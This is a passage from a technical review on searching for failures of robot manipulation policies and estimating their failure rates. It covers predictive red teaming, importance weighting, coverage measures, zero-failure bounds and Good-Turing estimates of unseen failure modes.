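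Anwar and colleagues also replayed existing results from real robots and simulation. The published abstract reports a 50 per cent reduction for a fixed testing budget, apparently in the error of the estimated average performance. Predictions of the full distribution of results improved only marginally. They also found that testing all the policies on one task before moving to the next often takes less effort, which a tester could do without an adaptive search.

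Their rule looks only one step ahead, so it may reject a time-consuming change of task that would be worthwhile over the next ten trials. It also assumes that each changeover takes a fixed time, although a real one can take much longer when something goes wrong. Even so, a rule of this kind would suit the camera and table changes in Liao and colleagues' experiment, where the search treated every condition as equally easy to set up.

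### Where to collect more demonstrations

A map of a policy's performance should help developers decide where to collect more training data. Liao and colleagues found that collecting demonstrations where the policy does worst was not the best choice.

They compared two plans for collecting demonstrations, both based on the same search results and using the same number of conditions. The first collected demonstrations wherever the policy had failed during testing. The second considered the whole space, including untested conditions, and chose those with the lowest predicted scores among the surrogate's more confident predictions. The team then retrained the policy on each set of demonstrations and tested it again in every condition.

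On the cup task, the policy scored lower before retraining in the second plan's conditions, averaging 0.23 out of 3, compared with 0.50 in the first plan's. But retraining with the first plan raised the average over all conditions by 0.61 points, and with the second by only 0.45. The first plan also led to larger gains on the pot task, where scores rose by 0.36 to 1.85 points out of 6, depending on the table height and camera position, compared with 0.08 to 0.84 for the second.

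Both plans improved the selected conditions by similar amounts, but the other conditions improved more with demonstrations at the observed failures. Some of the worst conditions may be hard for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the task, so training on them may not help elsewhere. Scores fell in a few conditions after the extra training.

The experiment shows that a low score is a poor guide to the value of new data. It does not show that collecting data at observed failures is better than collecting it at random, because each comparison relied on a single testing run and no third policy was trained on demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions.

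### Predicting a failure without running the robot

Some methods try to avoid most hardware trials. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edit camera images to imitate a new condition and use the policy's internal response to predict how much its performance will drop.

1. An image-editing model changes ordinary pictures of the scene, for example by making the table blue or adding a person beside it. It produces four versions of each picture. A vision-language model picks the most faithful one, or discards all four.
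2. The program feeds the edited picture to the policy and records the activity in one of its internal layers. It measures how far this is from the policy's most similar responses to training images.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture as an anomaly.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of edited pictures flagged.

The program sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures it flags roughly matches the policy's failure rate under ordinary conditions. If the policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the program flags about 35 per cent of ordinary pictures. If it then flags 80 of 100 pictures with a blue table, it predicts a success rate of 20 per cent with that table.

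Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 hardware trials. They tested two grasping policies under twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 trials for each policy in each condition. The changes included coloured lights, coloured tables, extra objects, a person standing close by and a different table height. Their effects would have been hard to guess. For one policy, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while the person made almost no difference.

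The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured order of the conditions was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match.

Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is fair for the first policy but generous for the second. Even a perfect prediction would differ by at most about 9 points on average from a rate measured in 20 trials, so chance does not explain the second policy's error of 19 points. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which conditions to test first than for replacing the tests.

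Unrealistic editing does not seem to be the main source of error. When the team used real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited pictures, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, although there were only about 20 photographs per condition rather than 100. A scene can look unfamiliar to a policy without making it fail. The method also misses anything not visible to a camera, such as an object's greater weight, and it uses only the first images of each rollout.

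The predictions helped with training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to perform worst. Success rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lighting and table colours. They did not compare these demonstrations with the same number collected in other conditions, so the result does not contradict the finding of Liao and colleagues.

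Majumdar and colleagues chose all twelve conditions in advance, so their method is not yet an adaptive search. They suggest running it in rounds, with each round adding conditions similar to those that looked worst in the previous round. Such predictions could also be a better starting point for a search on hardware than 30 random trials.

A later system replaces the anomaly detector with a simulated rollout. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, so a policy could attempt a whole task in an edited scene. The team compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its own policy.

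The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately under ordinary conditions. For the strongest version, it also predicted which kinds of change would do the most harm. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though this covers only a few kinds of change. The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, so they overstate how often the robot would fail. The rollouts lasted only eight seconds, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and people still had to score the videos.

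Simulated video is most attractive for tests that would be dangerous on hardware. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often a predicted danger turns out to be real.

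## What does a failure rate found by search mean?

A search's hit rate, the share of its tests that end in failure, is a poor guide to how often the policy will fail in use. A tester can convert the hit rate into an estimate of the failure rate in use by weighting each failure to correct for the search's bias toward difficult scenes. This saves the most testing when failures are rare. It requires a deployment distribution and a record of how likely the search was to choose each test, both of which searches for VLA failures have generally lacked.

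### A drop in success with no change in the policy

Kanwal and colleagues write in their abstract that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", although the only change was that scenes were chosen by search instead of generated at random. For both methods, they divide the number of failed scenes by the number of scenes run and call the result the failure rate. This estimates a failure rate for scenes drawn the way their random program draws them, but with a search it gives a hit rate, the share of the search's chosen scenes in which the policy failed. A better search would lower GR00T's apparent success rate further, and a search that had learned nothing would leave it near 64.4 per cent.

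Even the 64.4 per cent does not measure how often a robot would fail in a home or a factory, because the program picks objects and positions at random. A robot that mostly handled drinks cans would face a different mix of scenes and would probably fail at a different rate.

### Giving each failure a weight

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the search picks condition *x*. The failure rate is Σ *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the share of use and *F*(*x*) the chance of failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the total unchanged:

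Σ *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the search's own tests in which each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. This ratio is the importance weight, *w*(*x*). After *n* tests, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the search picks a condition ten times as often as it occurs in use, ten failures there count as one. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the search has some chance of picking every condition in which the policy can fail in use.

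In an invented example, 90 per cent of deployment falls in region A, where the policy fails 5 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent falls in region B, where it fails 60 per cent of the time. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 10.5 per cent. A search runs 200 tests, concentrated in B.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deployment | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tests | 40 | 160 |
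| Share of tests | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Failures | 2 | 96 |
| Weight of each failure | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Weighted failures | 9 | 12 |

The hit rate is 98 out of 200, or 49 per cent, which is almost five times the true rate. The weighted failures add up to 21 out of 200, or 10.5 per cent.

The estimate is exactly right only because each region in the example has the expected number of failures. In a real run, one more failure in A would raise the estimate by 2.25 percentage points, while one more in B would raise it by 0.06. About one time in eight, the policy would pass all 40 tests in A, and the estimate would then be around 6 per cent.

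The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. With *n*_A tests in region A and *n*_B in region B, it is

√(0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95 / *n*_A + 0.1² × 0.60 × 0.40 / *n*_B).

The table compares the search with 200 random tests and with a third plan that runs 160 tests in A and 40 in B.

| Plan | Expected failures | Standard error (percentage points) | Random tests needed for the same precision |
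|---|---|---|---|
| Search: 40 in A, 160 in B | 98 | 3.1 | 96 |
| Random: about 180 in A, 20 in B | 21 | 2.2 | 200 |
| 160 in A, 40 in B | 32 | 1.7 | 313 |

The search finds by far the most failures and gives the worst estimate of the failure rate. Region A accounts for 4.5 of the rate's 10.5 percentage points, and the search hardly tested it. The third plan is almost exactly the best possible split for estimating the rate. It tests region B at twice its share of deployment, while the search tests it at eight times its share.

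### Why weighting pays when failures are rare

Random testing is hard to improve on when failures are common. For a policy that fails in about 36 per cent of random scenes, as GR00T did, 200 random tests give a standard error of only 3.4 percentage points. When failures are rare, the policy succeeds in most random tests, and those tests add little information.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that walks a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, over uneven ground. The policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. Random testing would need about 2,800 rollouts on average to find one failure, and 280,000 to find a hundred.

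Their program can place any of 10,000 bumps and hollows near the robot at each step. A small neural network, trained on earlier rollouts, scores the risk of each one. If the highest score is above 0.3, the program usually picks one at random, favouring high scores, with 1 per cent of the probability spread evenly over all 10,000. Otherwise it treats them all as equally likely. A rollout's weight is the product of the ratios *p*/*q* at all its steps.

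He and colleagues ran about 120,000 weighted rollouts. On random terrain, the original policy would have failed about 43 times in that many rollouts. On terrain chosen using risk scores, it failed at least 681 times, counting only failures on matching tests that an improved policy passed. The improved policy failed 335 tests that the original had passed. These counts reflect the search's mix of terrain. The weighted estimates of the actual failure rates are 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved one.

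With rare failures, the two-region example shows why weighting helps so much. Suppose B is 0.1 per cent of deployment and the policy fails there 30 per cent of the time, while in A it fails once in 100,000 rollouts. The overall rate is 3.1 in 10,000, close to the Go2's, and 97 per cent of all failures happen in B. With 10,000 random tests, the standard error is 57 per cent of the rate. With 5,000 tests in each region, it is 15 per cent, and random testing would need about 150,000 tests to match that. Concentrating on B now improves the estimate because nearly all deployment failures happen there.

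### Finding one failure or estimating the rate

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a failure predictor speeds up each of these tasks. They used policies that drive a simulated car and policies that keep a simulated humanoid standing. For the car, the test condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was a collision with a wall. For the humanoid, the test condition was the starting pose, and a failure was a fall.

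The typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 rollouts, too rarely for a failure predictor to learn from its falls. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on records of weaker versions of the policy from earlier in its training. This approach assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

To find a failure, the program drew a batch of ordinary conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, repeating this until the policy failed. To estimate the rate, it drew ordinary conditions one at a time and accepted each with probability √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the predicted chance of failure. This makes *q*(*x*) proportional to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*).

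The rule has a square root because it minimises the variance of the estimate, which depends on Σ *p*(*x*)²*F*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). This sum is smallest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)√*F*(*x*). In the first two-region example, failure is 12 times as likely in B as in A, but the rule raises B's share of the tests relative to A's by a factor of only √12, or about 3.5. It would send about 144 of the 200 tests to A and 56 to B.

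| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Rollouts to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Rollouts to estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rollouts to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 times | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. The speed-up for estimating the rate is much smaller because a search can stop at the first failure, wherever it occurs, while an estimate has to cover every region that contributes substantially to the rate. Finding a humanoid failure took an expected 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but the speed-up falls to 61 times when the predictor's 70 minutes of training are included.

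The estimates only had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95 per cent of runs. Uesato and colleagues could check this because they had separately measured the humanoid's true rate with 20 million rollouts. Even for such a loose target, 15,000 rollouts at a minute each would take a real robot more than ten days.

A rough estimate can still be enough to choose between policies. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 had not failed once by the end of random testing, so those 36 could not be ranked. Choosing by weighted testing gave a policy more than three times as reliable as choosing by random testing.

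Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) report that demonstrating a car's safety in lifelike simulated traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one. These manoeuvres are sparse changes to otherwise natural traffic, and Feng and colleagues report that adding them greatly reduces the miles required while keeping the safety estimate unbiased.

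Making few changes also helps to limit how much the weights vary. A manoeuvre that is as likely in the test as in natural traffic has a ratio of 1 and leaves the product unchanged. If a hundred manoeuvres each had a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1, the weights could range from less than 0.0001 to more than 10,000.

In 2023, the group extended the method by training the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, this removes long periods of uneventful driving and keeps events such as a driver running a red light. The group tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added through augmented reality, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

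Such gains are possible because crashes are rare in ordinary driving. When a robot arm fails in a third of scenes, adaptive search can improve far less on random testing.

### Keeping the weights small

A weighted estimate can go badly wrong when the search almost never picks a condition that matters. Suppose an object is in a certain position in 1 per cent of deployment runs, and the policy always fails there. The surrogate wrongly predicts success there, so the search picks that position only once in 10,000 tests. Each failure there has a weight of 100.

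In 98 per cent of 200-test runs, the search never tries the position, so the estimate leaves out the whole percentage point. In nearly all the other runs, the search tries the position once, and that failure adds 50 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, as the theory predicts, but too low in almost every run.

Mixing in ordinary samples prevents this. If one test in ten comes from the deployment distribution regardless of the surrogate, *q*(*x*) is at least a tenth of *p*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 10.

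| Share of ordinary samples | Weight at the neglected position | Chance of testing it in 200 tests | Effect of one failure there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | 50 points |
| One in ten | 9.2 | 20% | 4.6 points |
| Half | 2.0 | 64% | 1.0 point |

The protection makes sampling less efficient when the surrogate is accurate, because ordinary samples seldom find rare failures. It is also weaker for a sequence of choices, because the ratios multiply. The 1 per cent share used by He and colleagues limits the ratio at each step to 100, but the combined ratio over two steps can still reach 10,000.

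A cap on the weights also makes it possible to guarantee an upper limit on the failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply to weighted failures, because it requires every test to count as 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does apply. They first use a surrogate to locate the failures. They then draw a share *α* of fresh tests from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, which keeps every weight at or below *W* = 1/(1 − *α*). With confidence 1 − *β*, the failure rate is at most

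*m* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*) / (3(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of tests, and *m* and *V* are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes.

Dietrich and colleagues used this to check sets of starting conditions that a simplified model had classed as safe. In one example, a car had to brake in time to avoid the car in front. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the test allowed only 3. The policy failed in a small region near the edge of the set, and its true failure rate was 0.845 per cent. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for an ordinary bound from random tests.

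The gain was smaller for a simulated drone with 12 state variables, partly because the surrogate missed some failures. After a million tests, the weighted bound was 1.38 per cent and the ordinary bound was 1.43 per cent. The true rate was about 1.37 per cent.

With a small budget, the last term of the formula is large. For 200 rollouts, 95 per cent confidence and weights of up to 10, it adds 43 percentage points to the bound even if the policy never fails. With weights of up to 2, it still adds almost 9 points.

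He and colleagues had an even smaller budget of 50 weighted trials, in which a real arm had to put a banana on a plate. They estimate that the original π0.5 policy failed 11.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.2 to 16.7. Their effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², was 12.4, meaning that the 50 weighted trials carried about as much information as 12.4 equally weighted ones. They conclude that their estimates are imprecise.

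The effective sample size is more a warning sign than an exact measure of precision. In the first two-region example, the search has an effective sample size of 49, but its estimate is as precise as one from 96 random tests. The interval for the banana task is also narrower than 50 random trials would normally give.

However, that interval may be too optimistic. He and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling their recorded trials, which cannot account for failures that did not happen to occur in the most heavily weighted trials. If they mixed in one ordinary sample in ten, as they did when collecting training data, a trial could have a weight of up to 10. One failure in a trial with a weight of 10 would add 20 points to the estimate.

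### When the search misses a whole region

Gao and Karniadakis (2025) show in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* how large the error can be when a search misses one kind of failure. They studied the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws samples and shifts its sampling distribution towards those that fail or nearly fail. After the last round, it calculates a weighted estimate.

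One of their test problems has two inputs and three separate failure regions, the third of which is easy to miss. They compared a standard version of the method, whose sampling distribution has three or six clusters, with a new version that starts with a much wider distribution and gradually narrows it. The table shows how far the average of 50 repeated estimates was from the true failure rate, as a percentage of that rate. Failures are rarer at higher thresholds.

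| Threshold | Standard, three clusters | Standard, six clusters | Wide start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.8 |
| 4.5 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 8.4 |

Gao and Karniadakis attribute the standard method's errors to no samples reaching the third failure region. A missed region adds no failures to the weighted sum, so the estimated failure rate is too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Adding clusters did not help, because a cluster can only move towards failures that the samples have already reached.

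Repeating the search would not necessarily reveal the problem, because a tester could trust estimates that agree closely but are wrong. With three clusters at the highest threshold, the average of the standard method's estimates was 24 per cent off. Their spread was only 7 per cent of their mean, compared with 15 per cent for the more accurate method.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. If their predictor underrates the chance of failure in some conditions, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. They expect their predictor to err toward predicting failure, because it learned from weaker policies that failed more often. They also suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones. The tester uses the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures, and the weighted estimate otherwise. Running both takes at most twice as many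 tests as random testing alone.

### What the tester has to know and record

The weights are only as accurate as the assumed deployment distribution. He et al. treat all 10,000 kinds of terrain as equally common, so 3.6 in 10,000 is the failure rate for a robot that meets each of them equally often. They note that this pool may not match real deployment. In the first two-region example, if B made up 20 per cent of deployment instead of 10, the true rate would be 16 per cent instead of 10.5, and more tests would not reveal the mistake. The problem is harder for spoken instructions, because a tester would need to know how often people use each possible wording.

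The tester also needs to record the probability with which the search selected each condition, at the time of selection. If the surrogate learns from every result, these probabilities change after every test. He et al. avoid this by fixing their risk model before the evaluation starts. A tester who has recorded the conditions, outcomes and selection probabilities can later recalculate the failure rate for a different deployment without running the robot again.

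A search that always runs the candidate with the highest score does not supply usable probabilities. Once FATE-VLA has generated its candidates, the top one is certain to run and the others have no chance. Because the candidates are random, a tester could in principle calculate *q*(*x*), the probability that the search runs condition *x*. If a search draws ten candidates from the deployment distribution *p*, and *G* is the share of all conditions that score lower than *x*, then *q*(*x*) = 10*p*(*x*)*G*⁹. A condition that outscores half of the others would have a weight, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), of about 51. One that outscores only a tenth would have a weight of 100 million, so in practice the search would never test it.

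Uesato and colleagues chose the top candidate only when they wanted to find a failure, and switched to random acceptance to estimate the failure rate. Q-DEG and Eva-VLA are closer to supplying the probabilities needed for such an estimate, because CMA-ES draws scenes from a distribution with a known formula. However, Q-DEG's repair program then moves some of the objects. FATE-VLA could produce a failure rate if it chose scenes at random with probabilities based on their scores, mixed in ordinary scenes and logged the probability of each choice. With these changes, it would probably find fewer failures in the same number of tests.

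## How can testers know what a search has missed?

Testers can't fully know what a search has missed. They can measure coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions or behaviours that their tests have reached, and they can estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new. Neither figure applies to conditions outside the set. The estimate also assumes that testers draw conditions at random, which an adaptive search does not do.

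### Coverage depends on the space

The search by Kanwal and colleagues varies only which of seven objects the robot has to pick up and that object's position and orientation. However long it runs, it cannot find a failure caused by glare, because the light never changes. Software testers face the same limit. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer (a program that generates test inputs automatically) cannot find bugs in code that its inputs cannot reach.

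The random scenes of Wang and colleagues show how much a high coverage figure can leave out. The team measured the share of the table's area where the target object had appeared in at least one test. In each of four tasks, ten scenes covered about a tenth of the table, 100 covered just under two-thirds, and 1,000 covered all of it. They took this as a sign that their scenes were sufficient.

All of those scenes used the default lighting and camera position. The team reran the 1,434 tests that the seven policies had passed between them, changing either the lighting or the camera. Under brighter or dimmer light, 61.3 per cent still succeeded. When the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees, only 34.0 per cent did. Wang and colleagues do not report rerunning the tests unchanged, so chance may account for some of the new failures. It probably accounts for few of them,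 because on one task 95 per cent of the passes held up under the new lighting. The original tests had therefore missed two serious weaknesses despite their full coverage of positions.

A coverage figure also depends on how finely the tester divides the space. Wang and colleagues' results match what random placement would give on a table divided into about 100 equal regions. With 10,000 smaller regions, the same 1,000 scenes would have covered only about 10 per cent of them. The team acknowledges that its measure may not be the best, and says that no established measure exists for VLAs.

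Extra parameters make full coverage impossible. Eight parameters with ten levels each form 10⁸, or 100 million, cells, so 30,000 tests can reach at most 0.03 per cent of them. That is a realistic number of tests for a simulator. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports 30,000 simulated tests of a scripted pick-and-place program, with eight parameters, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. Only 20,000 of those tests varied all eight, so they could cover at most 0.02 per cent of such a grid.

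### Cheaper ways to spread the tests

Latin hypercube sampling covers the range of each parameter evenly but does not aim to cover combinations of parameters. For *n* tests, the tester divides each parameter's range into *n* equal slices and uses each slice exactly once. Five tests could combine position slices 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with light slices 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. Each slice of both ranges then gets one test, while five random tests would reach only 3.4 of the five position slices on average.

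Matching slice 1 with slice 1, slice 2 with slice 2 and so on would also meet this requirement, but would put all the tests along a diagonal. None would combine the left end of the table with bright light. Testers can avoid this by choosing an arrangement that keeps the tests far apart, as Kim did.

An all-pairs design covers every combination of two levels. The invented example below has three factors with two levels each, so testing every combination of all three factors would take eight tests.

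| Test | Mug | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Bright | Usual place |
| 2 | Upright | Dim | Shifted |
| 3 | On its side | Bright | Shifted |
| 4 | On its side | Dim | Usual place |

Any two levels of different factors, such as dim light and a shifted camera, appear together in one of the four tests. But no test has the mug on its side in dim light with a shifted camera, so the design would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

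The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Eight parameters with ten levels each have 2,800 pairs of levels, and a single test includes 28 of them. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 100 tests, and a known design does it in 121. Testing every full combination would take 100 million tests.

With so few tests, most pairs appear only once or twice. If a policy fails half the time under some pair of conditions, a single test of that pair has an even chance of missing the problem. A failure can also be hard to explain, because each test sets every factor at once. Nine tests could in principle cover every pair of the 42 changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, with each change switched on or off. But most of those tests would apply a dozen or more changes together, and if a policy failed them all, the tester could not tell which pairs mattered.

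### Counting behaviours instead of conditions

Many different scenes can end in the same missed grasp, so a tester may prefer to count failures by what the robot did. Kim sorts them into four modes: missed grasps, lost grips, collisions, and timeouts. An arm with a two-fingered gripper failed in all four ways, while all 2,568 failures of a second arm, which had a suction gripper, were missed grasps.

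The tests of the second arm thus covered one of four failure modes. According to Kim, the arm did not lose its grip because suction holds an object firmly across the range of friction and mass tested. But the tests of this arm also varied fewer parameters. The low coverage could mean that the arm has fewer ways to fail, that the tests were too narrow, or both.

The same uncertainty affects finer measures of behaviour. Q-DEG's archive has 10,000 cells for different internal responses of the policy. A tester can't tell in advance how many of these cells the policy can reach, so an archive that is 20 per cent full might be nearly complete.

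### What zero failures shows

Suppose that a policy completes *n* rollouts without a failure, under conditions drawn independently from the deployment distribution. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of this result is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Rollouts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at Pantograph's pace |
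|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 weeks |

Even with a bound on how often the policy fails, testers can't conclude that it never fails. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that even a year of fuzzing without finding a bug gives no confidence that a program is free of bugs.

Three hundred tests chosen by a search do not give such a bound without further assumptions. If the surrogate model wrongly predicts success in some position, the search can avoid that position in all 300 tests. If the position makes up 5 per cent of deployment, 300 tests drawn at random from deployment would all miss it only about one time in five million.

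Passing 300 tests chosen by a search for difficult conditions is stronger evidence than passing 300 random tests only if the search was at least as likely as random draws to hit a failure. A search that has found no failures gives little reason to believe that it was. If a policy passed 300 FATE-VLA tests in a row, for example, the method would only have spread the tests out, because its surrogate needs at least one failure to learn from.

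A tester can recover a bound by mixing in ordinary draws. If each test has a one in ten chance of being a fresh draw from deployment, each test fails with a probability of at least *r*/10, whatever the search does the rest of the time. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on *r* is about 10 per cent. If half the tests are ordinary draws, it is about 2 per cent. The ordinary draws alone would give roughly the same bounds, so the searched tests do not improve the guarantee.

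### Estimating what has not yet appeared

When tests do find failures, the rare ones hold a clue to what is still missing. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to use such clues while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Their estimate is

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of tests and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

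This works because any test in the record can be treated as if it had been run last. Its result would then have been new only if no other test had shown the same kind of result. The share of tests for which this is true, *f*₁/*n*, is therefore a natural estimate of how often a further test will show a new kind.

In an invented example, a tester runs 200 random rollouts and groups the 60 failures by what went wrong.

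| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Missed the object | 35 |
| Dropped it | 14 |
| Picked up the wrong object | 8 |
| Knocked over a bottle | 1 |
| Jammed the arm against a cabinet | 1 |
| Closed a drawer on the object | 1 |

Three kinds appeared once, so the chance that the next rollout shows a new kind of failure is about 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. This estimate depends on how the tester groups the failures. If the tester decided that the 14 drops had 14 different causes, it would rise to 8.5 per cent. If all 60 failures counted as a single kind, it would fall to zero.

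Böhme brought the method into software testing by comparing a fuzzer with an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. An ecologist who keeps catching species seen only once can expect many more species to remain undiscovered. In a robot test, the species would be the failure modes.

The formula assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption, because they save any input that reaches new code and alter it to make further inputs. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer of this type, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and reported that the estimates had reasonably low bias.

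Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for random fuzzing substantially understated the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapted. An adaptive fuzzer saves inputs that help it get further into the program, so its chance of finding a particular error rises over time, but the estimate relies on tests from before the improvement. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop testing too early, when reaching the permitted risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

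Corrections exist, but they are still inaccurate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared three estimates on eight programs tested with an adaptive fuzzer. One was at least 100 times too low on average for every program, an error that makes an undertested system look safe. Another was typically about 70 times too high, and the paper's own improved version about 33 times too high. Estimates that are too high lead testers to spend longer on testing than they need to.

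Lee and Böhme's improvement deals with tests that reveal several new things at once. In one illustration, the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of new code, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, which gives 3 per cent. A robot tester could likewise count one surprise when the arm drops a mug, knocks over a bottle and spills water in a single rollout.

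A failure search on a robot is likely to make the estimate unreliable in the same way. If it finds 130 failures in 200 tests and nearly all of them are missed grasps, few kinds will have appeared exactly once, and the estimate will be close to zero even though new kinds may appear as soon as the search moves to another part of the table. A robot tester also has far less data than a fuzzer, which can run thousands of inputs per second. With 200 rollouts, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.5 per cent.

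Even an accurate estimate applies only to further testing by the same method, not to ordinary use. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no more efficient a fuzzer than the tester finds a weakness the tester missed. For a robot search, the figure would be the chance that the search's next test shows something new. To estimate how often customers will meet an unknown failure, the tester needs random samples from deployment.

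### Does a search keep returning to one weakness?

Supporters of adaptive search object that broad sampling wastes tests. Kim argues that much of uniform testing covers conditions where success is almost certain or almost impossible, and so provides little information about the conditions in between. Critics worry that adaptive search can also waste tests, by finding one weakness and then testing it repeatedly.

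Both problems are real, and FATE-VLA's loss of object coverage on GR00T is an example of the second.

The focusing in Kim's method can also hide a weakness. After 10,000 evenly spread tests of the two-fingered arm, Kim divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and ran 10,000 more tests within the bins where the success rate was between 30 and 70 per cent. Suppose that a robot fails only when an object is in both the heaviest of ten weight bins and the most slippery of ten friction bins. It would succeed in about 90 per cent of the evenly spread tests in each of those two bins, so neither would qualify for more tests. The focused tests would therefore avoid the weakness, which the evenly spread tests would hit about 100 times.

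Testers usually address the concentration problem by rewarding variety, as the distance term in FATE-VLA and the archive in Q-DEG do, and by restarting the search several times. If a single run has a 30 per cent chance of reaching some separate weakness, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five independent runs will reach it. However, restarts use up tests, because a search split into five runs of 40 must learn from scratch in each run what it would learn once in a single run of 200.

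Both remedies search only the parameters that the tester chose to vary. A distance term spreads tests across those parameters, and every restart uses the same ones. If the light never changes, the search cannot find a failure caused by glare, however many times it is run. Agreement between restarts is therefore weak evidence that the search is complete, as it was in the experiments of Gao and Karniadakis.

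A separate batch of random tests is a better check, provided that it varies things the search held fixed. If 50 such tests reveal a failure mode that is absent from the archive, the search missed that mode. If they reveal none, the chance that another random test would show an unknown mode is at most about 6 per cent, by the same zero-failure formula used for failures.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop the search when a fixed budget runs out. Fuzzing researchers have proposed rules based on progress. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches of a program in 15 minutes.

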